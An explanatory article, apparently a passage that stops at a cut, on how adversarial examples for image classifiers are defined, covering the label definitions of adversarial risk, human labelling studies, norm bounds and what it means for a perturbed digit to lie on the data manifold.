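# Defining on-manifold adversarial examples when the true label distribution is unknown

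## Adversarial examples, data manifolds and label probabilities

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a machine-learning classifier labels it wrongly, although its correct label has not changed. The best-known cases are photographs with changes too faint for a person to notice. Researchers first reported adversarial examples in deep neural networks in 2013, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) still describes them as a "decade long unsolved problem".

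An on-manifold adversarial example must also look like data the world could have produced, such as a digit that somebody might have written with a pen. The changes can then be visible and meaningful, which makes it much harder to check that the correct label hasn't changed. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, proposed deciding this by the true probabilities of labels given inputs, but nobody knows those probabilities.

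### How an attack works

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns a label. For a small greyscale image of a handwritten digit, x is a list of 784 numbers, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 grid. Each number ranges from 0 for background to 1 for full ink. A neural network turns these numbers into ten probabilities, one per digit, and the digit with the highest probability becomes the label. A loss function L(f(x), y) measures how badly the output fits the correct label y. The usual choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the network assigns to y. A probability of 0.9 for the correct digit gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 gives about 4.6.

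Training adjusts the network's internal weights to bring the average loss down over many labelled examples. An attack leaves the weights alone and adjusts the input to push the loss up. For an image x with label y, the attacker looks for the change δ that solves

max over δ of L(f(x + δ), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε,

with every pixel of x + δ staying between 0 and 1. The symbol ‖δ‖∞ stands for the L-infinity norm, which is the largest change to any single pixel, and ε is the attacker's budget. Stutz and colleagues set ε to 0.3, so a blank pixel could turn 30% grey, and so could all the others at the same time. If the classifier gives x + δ a label other than y, the result is a regular adversarial example. Nothing in the formula requires it to resemble real handwriting.

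For a real network this maximisation has no neat solution, so attackers climb towards one in small steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used projected gradient descent, in which each step has the form

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇L) ).

The gradient ∇L holds one number per pixel, whose sign shows whether making that pixel darker or lighter raises the loss. Each step moves every pixel by the same small amount α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then pulls back any pixel that has moved further than the budget ε allows. With ε = 0.3, a pixel that starts at 0.20 may end anywhere between 0 and 0.50, so if a step carries it to 0.52, the projection returns it to 0.50. The method is called projected gradient descent because raising the loss is the same as descending its negative. Stutz and colleagues ran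 up to 40 such steps from each of five random starting points, using the common optimiser Adam to set the step sizes, and stopped as soon as the predicted label changed.

The search can fail to find an adversarial example that exists. Mądry and colleagues restarted it 100,000 times on single images and found many peaks that were far apart but had very similar losses, which suggests that other gradient-based attacks would not do much better. They acknowledged that a few isolated, higher peaks might still exist, so a failed attack is good evidence, but not proof, that an image is safe.

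The formula keeps y fixed, so the original image's label is treated as the correct label of the altered image. The only justification for this is that the change stays within the budget ε. Mądry and colleagues wanted the set of allowed changes to capture which images look alike to people, and they called fuller notions of similarity an important direction for future research.

### Probabilities of labels

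Defining the correct label of an altered image requires an account of where correct labels come from. The standard account starts from a joint distribution p(x, y), the probability that input x occurs with label y.

A small invented case shows the parts. Let the classes be "5" and "6", and let x be a single feature, the gap at the lower left of the digit. Most people leave it open in a "5" and close it in a "6". Out of 1,000 digits, half of each class, suppose the counts are these:

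| Gap | Written as "5" | Written as "6" | Probability of "5" given the gap | More probable label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 50 | 350 | 0.125 | 6 |
| Narrow | 150 | 100 | 0.60 | 5 |
| Wide | 300 | 50 | 0.86 | 5 |

Dividing any count by 1,000 gives a value of the joint distribution, so p(narrow, 5) is 0.15. The class-conditional distribution p(x|y) gives the probability of an input within one class. Of the 500 fives, 150 have a narrow gap, so p(narrow|5) is 0.3. The posterior p(y|x) runs the other way and gives the probability of a label once the input is known. Of the 250 digits with a narrow gap, 150 are fives, so p(5|narrow) is 0.6. Bayes' rule links the two:

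p(y|x) = p(x|y) · p(y) / p(x).

p(y) is the share of inputs in class y, and p(x) is the overall probability of input x. For the narrow gap, the rule again gives 0.3 × 0.5 / 0.25 = 0.6.

The posterior depends on how common each class is, as well as on how people write. Suppose everybody's handwriting stays the same but sixes become three times as common as fives. The probability of "5" given a narrow gap then falls from 0.6 to about 0.33, and the more probable label changes to "6". Bayes' rule also divides by p(x), so an input that never occurs, for which p(x) is zero, has no posterior.

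The Bayes classifier always picks the label with the highest posterior. In the table, it misclassifies the 50 closed fives, the 100 narrow sixes and the 50 wide sixes, which is 200 of the 1,000 digits, or an error rate of 20%. No rule that uses only the gap can do better, because choosing a different label in any row would misclassify the larger group. The remaining errors come from how people write the digits, such as closing their fives.

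Counting is enough to fill in such a table when there are three possible inputs, but not when each input has 784 pixels. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) states the usual position in machine learning, that the true distribution is unknown and researchers have only a finite set of samples from it.

### The manifold hypothesis

If each pixel can take 256 shades, there are roughly 10 to the power of 1,888 different 28-by-28 images, and hardly any of them show a digit. In *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024) imagine choosing every pixel value at random, again and again, until a person recognises a natural image. In practice, that would never happen. Yet anyone who already has one natural image can always distort it slightly to get another.

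The manifold hypothesis holds that real data lie on or near a low-dimensional surface, the data manifold, inside the much larger space of possible inputs. Similarly, a curled sheet of paper sits in a three-dimensional room, but two coordinates are enough to locate any point on the sheet.

For handwritten digits, some directions along the sheet correspond to familiar properties. In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018) measured stroke thickness, stroke length, slant, width and height in MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. They computed slant as the angle by which a digit must be sheared sideways to set it upright. They also thinned the strokes by about 70% or doubled their thickness, and found that most of the results still looked very plausible. Changing the slant changes many pixels together, so a few quantities can account for much of the variation in an image's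 784 pixel values.

The number of dimensions is less certain. *Modelling the influence of data structure on learning in neural networks* (2019) gives about 14 for MNIST. For the digit "1" alone, *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) reports an expected range of 8 to 11, but the eight methods it compares gave estimates from 8 to 85 on the same 6,742 images. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (Schulte and Rügamer, 2026) shows that common estimators also give values that are too low when the true dimension is high, and notes that researchers still debate whether the manifold hypothesis is valid. All the estimates for digits are still far below 784, which is the part of the hypothesis that matters most here.

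A class manifold is the part of the data manifold that belongs to one class, such as the fives or the sixes. Schulte and Rügamer cite 2023 work by Brown and colleagues suggesting that the classes in common image datasets lie on separate, disconnected pieces. If this were strictly true, no image could belong to two classes, so every posterior on the data manifold would be 0 or 1. That is hard to believe of fives and sixes, because some hastily written digits could be either.

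### Codes and generative models

A point on a low-dimensional surface needs only a few coordinates. For an image, these coordinates are given by a latent code, written z, which is a short list of numbers. A decoder is a function, usually a neural network, that turns a code into an image, and an encoder turns an image into a code. *InfoGAN* (2016) gives an example from MNIST, with one code that has ten settings and two codes that vary continuously. Switching among the ten settings mostly changed which digit appeared. Varying one of the continuous codes tilted the digit from left to right, and varying the other changed its width.

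A model that produces new inputs resembling its training data is a generative model, and three families of them come up repeatedly in work on adversarial examples:

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) trains an encoder and a decoder together, so that the decoder can rebuild each image from its code while the codes stay close to a simple distribution from which one can later draw new ones.
- A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains a generator, which turns random codes into images, against a discriminator, which learns to tell those images from real ones.
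- A diffusion model learns to remove noise, and it generates an image, in the description that Chen (2026), in *How Generative Models Generate*, gives, by starting from noise and updating it step by step.

The word "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" (GAN) refers to the contest between the model's two networks, not to adversarial examples.

A generative model can also learn one class at a time, in which case it approximates p(x|y), the class-conditional distribution in Bayes' rule. Attackers can therefore use it to look for altered images that keep their class, for example altered images of the digit five that still show a five.

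### Three altered fives

Stutz and colleagues illustrate the problem with three altered versions of a handwritten "5" from EMNIST, a larger dataset similar to MNIST. Suppose a classifier labels the original correctly but labels each altered version "6".

The norm-bounded attack produced the speckled "5". Faint noise covers the image, including parts of the background that are blank in every real EMNIST digit. Any reader still sees a "5", and the classifier is plainly wrong. But handwriting doesn't produce this noise. If the data-generating process never produces such an image, the posterior over its labels is undefined, and the reader's judgment that it is a "5" must have some other basis.

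The reshaped "5" has no speckle. Its strokes have moved a little, as if a different person had written it, but it is still a "5". The classifier is again wrong to label it "6", this time on a digit that could occur in ordinary handwriting.

Reshaping the "5" further in the same direction closes the gap at its lower left, making it a "6". The classifier is right to call it a "6", but an attacker who keeps the original label, as the formula does, would still count this as a successful attack.

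The size of a change does not determine whether it alters the label. Closing the gap might take nine pixels from blank to full ink, a Euclidean distance of 3 (the square root of nine). This alters the label, yet it is a much smaller change than speckle that spends the whole budget of 0.3 on all 784 pixels, which lies at a distance of 8.4. The L-infinity norm reverses the order, with 1 for the closed gap and 0.3 for the speckle, but a harmless one-pixel shift of a single sharp-edged stroke also has an L-infinity norm of 1.

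Most people would classify the three images at a glance. An attack program that generates thousands of such images has only the original image's label, the distance from that image and perhaps a generative model trained on a finite sample. When it reports an adversarial "5", what justifies the claim that the label hasn't changed?

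## Which label a perturbed input should be judged by

A program that reports an adversarial "5" has compared the classifier's label for the altered image with some other label, and the result can depend on which other label it used. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2018) identifies three different comparisons in the literature. *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (Wang, Webb and Rainforth, 2019) notes that researchers often leave the choice implicit.

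### Three definitions

Let h be the classifier, x the original input, and x′ the altered input, within distance r of x. Let c be a function that gives every possible input exactly one true label, which assumes for now that no digits are ambiguous.

| Definition | x′ is adversarial if | What one needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction change | h(x′) ≠ h(x) | Only the classifier |
| Corrupted instance | h(x′) ≠ c(x) | The classifier and the original's true label |
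| Error region | h(x′) ≠ c(x′) | The classifier and the altered input's true label |

"Intriguing properties of neural networks", which first reported adversarial examples in deep networks, used the prediction-change definition. This definition works even on unlabelled data, but it ignores whether the classifier's predictions are correct. A network that gives every image the same wrong label never changes its prediction, so it has no adversarial examples under this definition.

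Under the corrupted-instance definition, x′ is a damaged copy of x, and the classifier should still predict the label of x. This requires one true label per test image, which any labelled dataset supplies. The attack formula of Mądry and colleagues, which keeps y fixed, uses this definition, and so does the "adversarial accuracy" that researchers usually publish for a model.

The error region is the set of inputs on which the classifier h and the true labeling function c differ. Under the error-region definition, an attacker succeeds by moving x into this set, so every successful attack causes a real mistake. But confirming the mistake requires the true label of an image that didn't exist until the attacker made it. Wang and colleagues call the definition "typically not measurable" and work with corrupted instances instead.

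Each definition leads to a measure of risk, the probability that a random input has an adversarial one within reach. For the error region it is

Risk(r) = Pr over x of [ some x′ within distance r of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x′) ].

Replacing c(x′) with h(x) or c(x) gives the other two risks. Diochnos and colleagues also define robustness as the average distance from a random input to the nearest adversarial one.

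The three definitions agree when two assumptions hold. The first is initial correctness, h(x) = c(x), which makes the prediction-change and corrupted-instance tests the same. The second, which Diochnos and colleagues call truth proximity, is that c(x′) = c(x) for every x′ within reach, and it makes the corrupted-instance and error-region tests the same.

The "5" with its gap closed breaks truth proximity. The original x is truly a "5" and the altered x′ is truly a "6". Three classifiers might answer as follows:

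| h(x) | h(x′) | Prediction change | Corrupted instance | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | Adversarial | Adversarial | Not adversarial |
| 5 | 5 | Not adversarial | Not adversarial | Adversarial |
| 6 | 6 | Not adversarial | Adversarial | Not adversarial |

Two of the definitions count x′ as adversarial in the top row, where the classifier labels both inputs correctly, but not in the middle row, where it mislabels x′. Diochnos and colleagues also mention a stricter definition from Suggala and colleagues, which none of the three rows meets because it requires h(x′) to differ from both c(x) and c(x′).

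A perfect classifier, with h = c everywhere, has no error region, so its error-region risk is zero at any distance. Its risk can be large under the other two definitions because its answer correctly changes wherever the true label does. *Sample Complexity of Robust Learning against Evasion Attacks* (2023) considers the extreme case where the attacker can move x anywhere. A classifier that gives every input the same label then has the lowest corrupted-instance risk, while c still has the lowest error-region risk.

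Diochnos and colleagues accept that the two simpler definitions may be useful approximations when c(x′) is unknown, but they object to treating an approximation as the definition.

### A case where the gap can be computed

Diochnos and colleagues studied how much the definitions can differ, using a problem simple enough for c to be known exactly. Each input is a string of 100 bits, and every string is equally likely. The true label is a monotone conjunction, meaning that it is 1 if all the bits in some fixed set are 1, and 0 otherwise. The attacker flips bits, and the distance is the number of flips.

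The learning algorithm, FIND-S, starts from the rule that all 100 bits must be 1. For each training example with label 1, it drops from the rule any bit that is 0 in that example. If the true rule involves 20 bits, only about one random string in a million satisfies it, so a training set of 7,232 strings almost never contains an example with label 1. FIND-S then keeps its starting rule, which labels nearly every string 0 and is almost always right.

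A random string has about 50 zeros among its 100 bits. An attacker must flip all of them to change the learned rule's output, so robustness is about 50 flips under the prediction-change and corrupted-instance definitions. But only about ten of those zeros fall among the 20 bits that determine the true label. Flipping these ten makes the true label 1 while the learned rule still outputs 0. This is an error, so robustness under the error-region definition is about ten flips.

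The experiments, averaged over 500 runs for each length of true rule, followed this pattern, but the size of the gap depends on the learner. A second algorithm, which learned rules of at most eight bits, had nearly the same robustness under all three definitions when the true rule had 20 bits or more. Flipping about four bits is enough to satisfy a rule that short, and the true label is usually still 0 at that point, so a changed prediction is nearly always a real mistake.

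The choice of definition also affects what can be learned. *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019) proves that no efficient algorithm can reliably learn monotone conjunctions with low error-region risk if the number of bits an adversary may flip grows faster than the logarithm of the input's length. Two long conjunctions with no bits in common will often give the same answers on the whole training set, so the learner cannot tell which is true.

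### The labelling oracle and two kinds of failure

Nobody can write down c for images. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) replace it with a labelling oracle, an idealised function O that gives every possible input either its true label or ⊥, for "un-labelable". In practice the oracle is a panel of people, who would answer "5" for the speckled "5" and ⊥ for pure static.

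The oracle also labels inputs that the data distribution never produces. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of adversarial examples, which might never arise in natural data although people agree on what they show. The speckled "5" therefore has a true label under the oracle, even where the posterior is undefined.

They use the oracle to distinguish two ways a classifier f can fail near an input x that it labels correctly. In both, the altered input x* lies within distance ε of x.

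- **Sensitivity example:** the prediction changes, f(x*) ≠ f(x), although the label is assumed to stay the same, O(x*) = O(x).
- **Invariance example:** the prediction stays the same, f(x*) = f(x), although the label changes, O(x*) ≠ O(x), and x* is still labelable.

The last condition matters because an attacker could otherwise smear a "5" into an unreadable blot and fault the classifier for still answering "5". A sensitivity example whose true label stays the same is adversarial under all three of Diochnos and colleagues' definitions, but an invariance example is adversarial only under the error-region definition. The ten-flip attack on FIND-S produces an invariance example.

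*Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of invariance examples. The researchers built a network that can run backwards, so that any set of values in its last layer corresponds to an image. Some of those values determine the class probabilities, and the classifier ignores the rest. The researchers combined the class values from one photograph with the ignored values from another and ran the network in reverse. The resulting image looked like the second photograph, but the network gave it exactly the same probabilities over all 1,000 classes as the first. A gradient-based version of the attack had the same effect on an ordinary network.

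Jacobsen and colleagues add that the same image can be an example of either failure, depending on which image the attacker starts from. Suppose a classifier classifies a "6" as a "5". The image is an invariance example if the attacker started from a correctly labelled "5", and a sensitivity example if the attacker started from a correctly labelled "6". Without a limit on the change, any ordinary test error would count as an invariance example, so Tramèr and colleagues keep the bound ε.

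Within a bound, the two failures trade off against each other. A classifier that gives every image the same label has no sensitivity examples but is maximally vulnerable to invariance examples. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2019), in *Exploiting Excessive Invariance Caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness*, describe a more realistic case, a digit classifier that first rounds every pixel to 0 (blank) or 1 (full ink), with the cut at 0.5. An attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.4 can darken a blank pixel only to 0.4 and fade an inked one only to 0.6. Rounding undoes both changes, so the classifier resists nearly all such noise. But a person sees a new grey stroke at 0.4 and an old one faded to 0.6, and may read a different digit.

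### What people saw in the altered digits

Tramèr and colleagues tested how often this happens on MNIST, the only image dataset on which anyone had trained models to resist large norm-bounded changes. Their automated attack takes a test image and searches for the closest match among training images of other digits, slightly rotating and shifting each one. It then moves the test image's pixels towards that match as far as the norm bound allows. The attack doesn't use a classifier. One of the researchers also tried to turn 50 test images into different digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the same bound.

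Forty people then each labelled 100 digits, half of which were unmodified. An altered image counted as a success if at least 70% of the people who saw it agreed on a label other than the original.

| Allowed change | Automated attack changed the label | Hand-made change changed the label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | – |
| Up to 0.3 per pixel | 21% | 26% |
| Up to 0.4 per pixel | 37% | 88% |
| A small number of pixels, by any amount | 55% | – |

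The people labeled the unmodified images reliably. All of them agreed on 98 of the 100, and more than 90% agreed on each of the other two.

Tramèr and colleagues then ran existing classifiers on the images whose label had changed. At a budget of 0.3, an undefended network matched the new human label on 33% of them, while one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method to resist changes of that size matched it on none. They also trained networks against budgets from 0 to 0.4, and the larger the budget, the less often the network's answers matched people's.

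The most telling result concerns a network from Zhang and colleagues with a proof that, for 87% of MNIST test images, no change of up to 0.4 per pixel can alter its correct answer. On the 100 automated images at that limit, the network gave the original label 96% of the time, as the proof would lead one to expect. But it gave the label that people chose only 63% of the time, and only 12% of the time on the 50 hand-made images. A network that always repeated the original label would get the same 63% and 12%, since people no longer chose that label for 37% of the automated images and 88% of the hand-made ones.

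The hand-made images don't show how often an ordinary attack changes the true label, because a person designed each of them to do so. They are still a fair test of the guarantee, which covers every possible change within the budget. The proof correctly shows that the model's answer stays the same under all these changes, but the answer stays right only if the true label doesn't change either.

Tramèr and colleagues suggest that a network can be accurate on ordinary test images and yet so unresponsive because of the way MNIST was cleaned up. Its digits are centred and straightened, so even an infinitely large version of the dataset might contain nothing like these in-between images. MNIST also lets networks rely on shortcuts. For instance, the number of pixels darker than 0.5 is a fairly good sign of an "8", and noise of 0.4 hardly changes it, but no person would recognise an "8" that way.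 When the researchers also trained networks on slightly rotated and shifted digits, the networks' answers matched people's more often, though still less often than the undefended network's did.

### A norm bound is an assumption about labels

*RobustBench* (2020), which describes a widely used public leaderboard of robust classifiers, states the assumption explicitly. It takes its bounds from earlier work, where researchers chose them so that "the true label should stay the same" for every image within the bound. This is truth proximity with ε as the distance.

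Whether the assumption holds depends on the image. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest change that gives x a different label. If ε is below ε*(x), the assumption holds for that image, but many larger, harmless changes go untested. If ε is above ε*(x), a classifier that satisfies the requirement must get at least one image wrong.

Some images have no good value of ε. In Euclidean distance, closing the gap in the "5" is a smaller change than the speckle, so any ε large enough to allow the speckle also allows the closed gap. Photographs have the same problem. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple at a Euclidean distance of 19, and random noise of the same size was imperceptible. A different measure of distance might do better, but they prove that constructing one that is always consistent with the labels is as hard as building a perfect classifier.

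### The case for small bounds

Norm bounds are still used for good practical reasons. A computer can measure the distance between two images almost instantly, and anyone can check the result without asking a panel of people. A bound also gives mathematicians a precise property to prove, as in Zhang and colleagues' guarantee. Even Jacobsen and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on excessive invariance, call robustness within a norm bound "a useful benchmark task".

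Early evidence also suggests that attacks aimed at a classifier usually leave the label unchanged. *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (2015) reports an experiment in which 349 people looked at original and altered MNIST digits and said whether each was a digit and, if so, which one. The overwhelming majority of the altered digits were still recognisable, and for about 97% of the source images the attack needed to alter no more than 14.29% of the pixels, or 112 of 784. In Tramèr and colleagues' study, by contrast, the successful changes to a few pixels altered only 26 on average. Whether the label changes depends on which pixels the attacker alters and for what purpose. An attacker who only wants to fool a poorly defended classifier does not need to alter the pixels that make a "5" a "5".

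The usual bounds for colour photographs are much smaller than for MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, the standard bound is 8/255, or about 0.03 per pixel. Addepalli, Jain and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*, argue that perturbations within this bound are imperceptible and therefore don't change the label. They say that perturbations of 16/255 change the label for some images, starting with low-contrast ones, and that perturbations of 32/255 often change it.

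Their training method targets this middle range. Up to three-quarters of the maximum bound, it requires the original label, as usual. Beyond that, it alternates between two kinds of altered image. For the first, the attack is penalized for moving away from the original on a learned measure of visual similarity, so the original label should still apply and the network learns to keep its prediction. The second comes from an unrestricted attack within the bound and may show a different class, so the network learns a blend of its predictions on the original and on a more heavily altered version. On CIFAR-10, against attacks at 16/255 that tend to preserve the label, this raised accuracy from 30.87% to 35.31%, with almost no loss on clean images. But the network's own predictions stand in for the oracle during training, with no human checking them, so its mistakes can pass into the labels it learns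 from.

The claim that 8/255 is safe has not fully held up. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) attacked their most robust network with versions of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images altered within that bound. The network misclassified 2,629 of them. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 then labelled those 2,629 images, and the researchers judged 727 invalid, meaning they no longer clearly showed the original class. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people made the same wrong choice as the network. Excluding the invalid images raised the network's accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%.

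Some CIFAR-10 images are hard to read even unaltered, but the three colleagues' accuracy was about 25% lower on the altered images than on the originals, so the attack accounts for much of the difficulty. Three people are a small panel, but the result also fits Addepalli and colleagues' observation that changes designed to fool a robust network tend to look like another class. Whether a bound is safe therefore depends partly on the classifier under attack. As classifiers improve, superficial changes stop fooling them, and more of the attacks that still succeed do so by changing what the picture shows.

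Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly uses small bounds and justifies them by what people can see. *Feature Statistics with Uncertainty Help Adversarial Robustness* (2025) notes that ε cannot be too large if the change is to remain imperceptible. In a survey for *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people tried to identify altered bird photographs, with changes ranging from 1/255 to 8/255. The instructions presented 8/255 as an example of a highly perturbed image. People should notice a change before it makes them mistake one bird for another, so a bound too small to notice should also preserve the label. For medical CT scans, *Adversarial robustness of a U-Net-based model observer for CT protocol optimization* (2026) states the underlying requirement that a human observer must perceive the same thing in the scan before and after the change.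 It describes a fixed bound as the common way of generating examples.

In *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, Johnson and Rim (2026) argue that the usual budgets have grown well past the point where changes are imperceptible. They return to defining adversarial examples by a change in the model's prediction, and limit the perturbation to a small fraction of the image's Euclidean length. Their training method matches a standard three-step method up to a fraction of 0.02. For a digit with 100 fully inked pixels, whose length is 10, that fraction allows a distance of 0.2, far less than the 3 needed to close the gap in the "5".

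Training against small changes can harm a model even when those changes preserve the true label. Tramèr and colleagues found that MNIST networks trained against changes of less than 0.1 per pixel were worse than an undefended network at noticing larger changes that altered the digit. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) continues research on this failure by examining large changes that don't change a model's answer and comparing the model with people.

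Small bounds also exclude the reshaped "5". Even shifting a sharp-edged stroke by one pixel exceeds a bound of 8/255 by a factor of more than thirty. For changes like this, we can no longer infer the label from the small size of the perturbation, so c(x′) has to be determined another way.

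## What it means for an input to be on or off the data manifold

Stutz and colleagues proposed using the true label probabilities to determine an altered image's label, which works only for images that the data distribution could produce. So we have to know whether the reshaped "5" or the speckled "5" still lies on the data manifold before asking what label it should have.

Researchers use "on the data manifold" in at least three senses. An image can lie exactly on the manifold, lie within some distance of it, or have a high density under p(x), which roughly means that images like it are common.

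### One raised pixel

If every real EMNIST digit leaves a particular border pixel blank, then a clean "5" with that pixel raised from 0 to 0.01 is not exactly on the manifold, although nobody could see the change. The altered digit has zero probability and therefore no posterior over labels, just like a square of static, even though anyone can read it.

A definition based on distance is less strict. *GeoDetect* (2026), a paper on detecting attacks on models that link images with text, assumes that clean data lie within a distance α of the manifold and attacked data at least γ away, with γ larger than α. The distances are between embeddings, the lists of numbers that a network computes from its inputs. The raised pixel moves our digit by 0.01, so the digit is near the manifold if we choose an α of 0.05 and off it if we choose 0.005.

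For density, the answer depends on how quickly p(x) falls away from the manifold. Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations*, write the density within a class as

p(x|y) = h(r) · p_M(x_M|y),

where x_M is the nearest point on the manifold, r is the distance to it, p_M is the density along the manifold, and h describes the falling away. If h is a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.01, the raised pixel reduces the density to 61% of the clean digit's. With a standard deviation of 0.001, it reduces it to less than a billionth of a billionth. And with no blur at all, p(x) can't be an ordinary density over 784 dimensions, because a low-dimensional surface has no volume there.

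Density also ranks images differently from distance. Suppose one person in a thousand writes a "5" with a looped tail:

| Image | Exactly on the manifold | Within 0.05 of it | Density, if h has a standard deviation of 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary "5" | Yes | Yes | High |
| Ordinary "5", one border pixel raised by 0.01 | No | Yes | 61% of the ordinary "5" |
| Looped "5" | Yes | Yes | About 0.1% of the ordinary "5" |
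| Speckled "5" | No | No | Practically zero |

Because h in the density formula is the same for every class, it cancels out of Bayes' rule, and an image off the manifold gets the same posterior as its nearest point on the manifold. The speckled "5" would then count as a "5", as long as the nearest real digit is still a "5". But Bordt and colleagues call their formula a simplifying assumption, and we can't check it with a dataset of clean digits, which contains no speckled ones.

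Early work on detecting attacks used these meanings interchangeably. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assumed that adversarial changes push an image off the manifold, reasoning that such changes are not meaningful. They measured how far an image was from a class with a density estimate, which is high when many training images of that class are close by. During an attack on MNIST digits, the estimate fell for the correct class and rose for the wrong one, and the two estimates usually crossed at about the point where the prediction changed.

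They computed this estimate from activity in the network's last hidden layer, though, not from pixels. The network derives its label from the same layer, so a changed prediction comes with a change in that layer's activity, wherever the image lies in pixel space. The starting assumption also overlooks meaningful changes that keep the label, as in the reshaped "5".

### Measuring the distance

Stutz and colleagues measured distances in pixel space, with a different method for each of two datasets. One was FONTS, a synthetic set of letters from a program whose workings they knew. For each adversarial letter x̃, they searched for the latent code whose image came closest to it:

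z̃ = argmin over z of ‖dec(z) − x̃‖₂,

where dec is the program's decoder. The image dec(z̃) is the projection of x̃ onto the manifold, and its Euclidean distance from x̃ is the distance to the manifold.

EMNIST has no known generator, so the manifold was approximated by a flat patch around each test image. The patch was spanned by the directions from the original test image to the 50 nearest neighbours of the adversarial digit. Least squares gave the combination of these directions closest to the perturbation δ, and the length of the remainder was used as the adversarial digit's distance from the approximate manifold.

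For 4,377 regular adversarial examples on FONTS, the projection onto the manifold was almost always the original test image, so the distance to the manifold was about the length of the whole perturbation. The 3,837 regular examples on EMNIST gave the same result, while 667 on-manifold examples, made by attacking latent codes, lay closer to the manifold. Stutz and colleagues concluded that regular adversarial examples leave the manifold at nearly a right angle.

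The search on FONTS kept the font and the letter fixed and varied only the six numbers that shift, shear, scale and rotate the image. It could therefore project an altered "A" only onto the same "A" in the same font, even if a "B" or another font's "A" was closer, so the measured distance is an upper bound on the true distance. The examples were very probably off the manifold, because none of the 1,000 fonts is likely to contain matching speckle, but the search could not have shown whether they had moved partway towards another letter.

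### Comparison with a random direction

The near-right angle is weak evidence about attacks, because random noise produces one too. A random direction in d dimensions has about √(k/d) of its length inside any given k-dimensional subspace. For 50 dimensions out of 784, this is 25%, so the component outside the subspace has √(1 − 0.25²), or 97%, of the full length. For the six parameters of FONTS, it has 99.6%.

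Adding noise unrelated to the classifier would therefore also move an input off the manifold by about the length of the noise. Such noise does leave the manifold, so the claim that regular adversarial examples are off it still holds. But the measurement doesn't show that attacks favour off-manifold directions, since they may leave the manifold only because nearly all directions lead off it.

Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, argue that attacks favour directions that point off the data manifold. In their account, training first brings the network's decision boundary very close to the manifold, then bends the boundary into shallow dimples so that each training image ends up on the correct side. A short step perpendicular to the manifold is therefore enough to cross the boundary.

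To test this, they approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, which pairs an encoder with a decoder to reproduce images. They divided the length of each perturbation by the length of its component along the manifold. Random noise gives a ratio of about √(d/k), and a higher ratio means that an attack is closer to perpendicular to the manifold than random noise is. They also ran an attack confined to the approximate manifold and compared the distance it needed with the distance an unrestricted attack needed. ImageNet, in the last row, is a large collection of photographs.

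| Dataset | Dimensions of the manifold | Ratio for random noise | Ratio for attacks | Distance needed on the manifold, relative to an unrestricted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 16 of 784 | 7 | 3.68 | 3.64 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 128 of 3,072 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 6.23 times |
| ImageNet | 3,584 of 150,528 | 6.48 | 5.5 | 5.70 times |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which attacks had less of their length along the manifold than noise would. On MNIST, they had nearly twice as much as noise. Shamir and colleagues think this may be because even a linear classifier can handle MNIST.

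The last column mostly repeats the column before it, so it adds little evidence that attacks depend on leaving the manifold. Over such short distances a network is nearly linear, and an attack confined to the manifold can use only the part of the slope that runs along it. It therefore has to go further, by the ratio of the full slope to that part. If a network's slope pointed in a random direction, an on-manifold attack on MNIST would have to go seven times as far as an unrestricted one, so the extra distance comes mainly from how few directions the manifold has.

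The autoencoder also approximated the manifold only roughly. Its reconstructions of MNIST digits were on average 2.1 away from the originals, about twice the distance an unrestricted attack needed.

Bordt and colleagues avoided this problem by generating an MNIST-like dataset from a VAE with ten latent numbers, so they knew the manifold exactly. They measured how much of the gradient of the network's score for its predicted class lay along the manifold. Chance would give 0.1. An ordinary network gave 0.31, and one trained against adversarial examples gave 0.68.

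These gradients follow the manifold about three times as closely as chance. But a gradient whose component along the manifold is 31% of its length has a perpendicular component that is 95% of its length, so the difference from chance would barely show in a comparison of total lengths, like the one on EMNIST. Bordt and colleagues found that gradients were more aligned with the manifold than chance on all six of their datasets, including CIFAR-10. This is hard to reconcile with Shamir and colleagues' result for CIFAR-10, although the two groups approximated the manifold differently, and Bordt's group measured gradients while Shamir's measured finished attacks.

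### The argument from gradients

Stutz and colleagues also give a theoretical reason why attacks should leave the manifold. It is similar to the reason that, from a level path on a hillside, the steepest way up is at right angles to the path.

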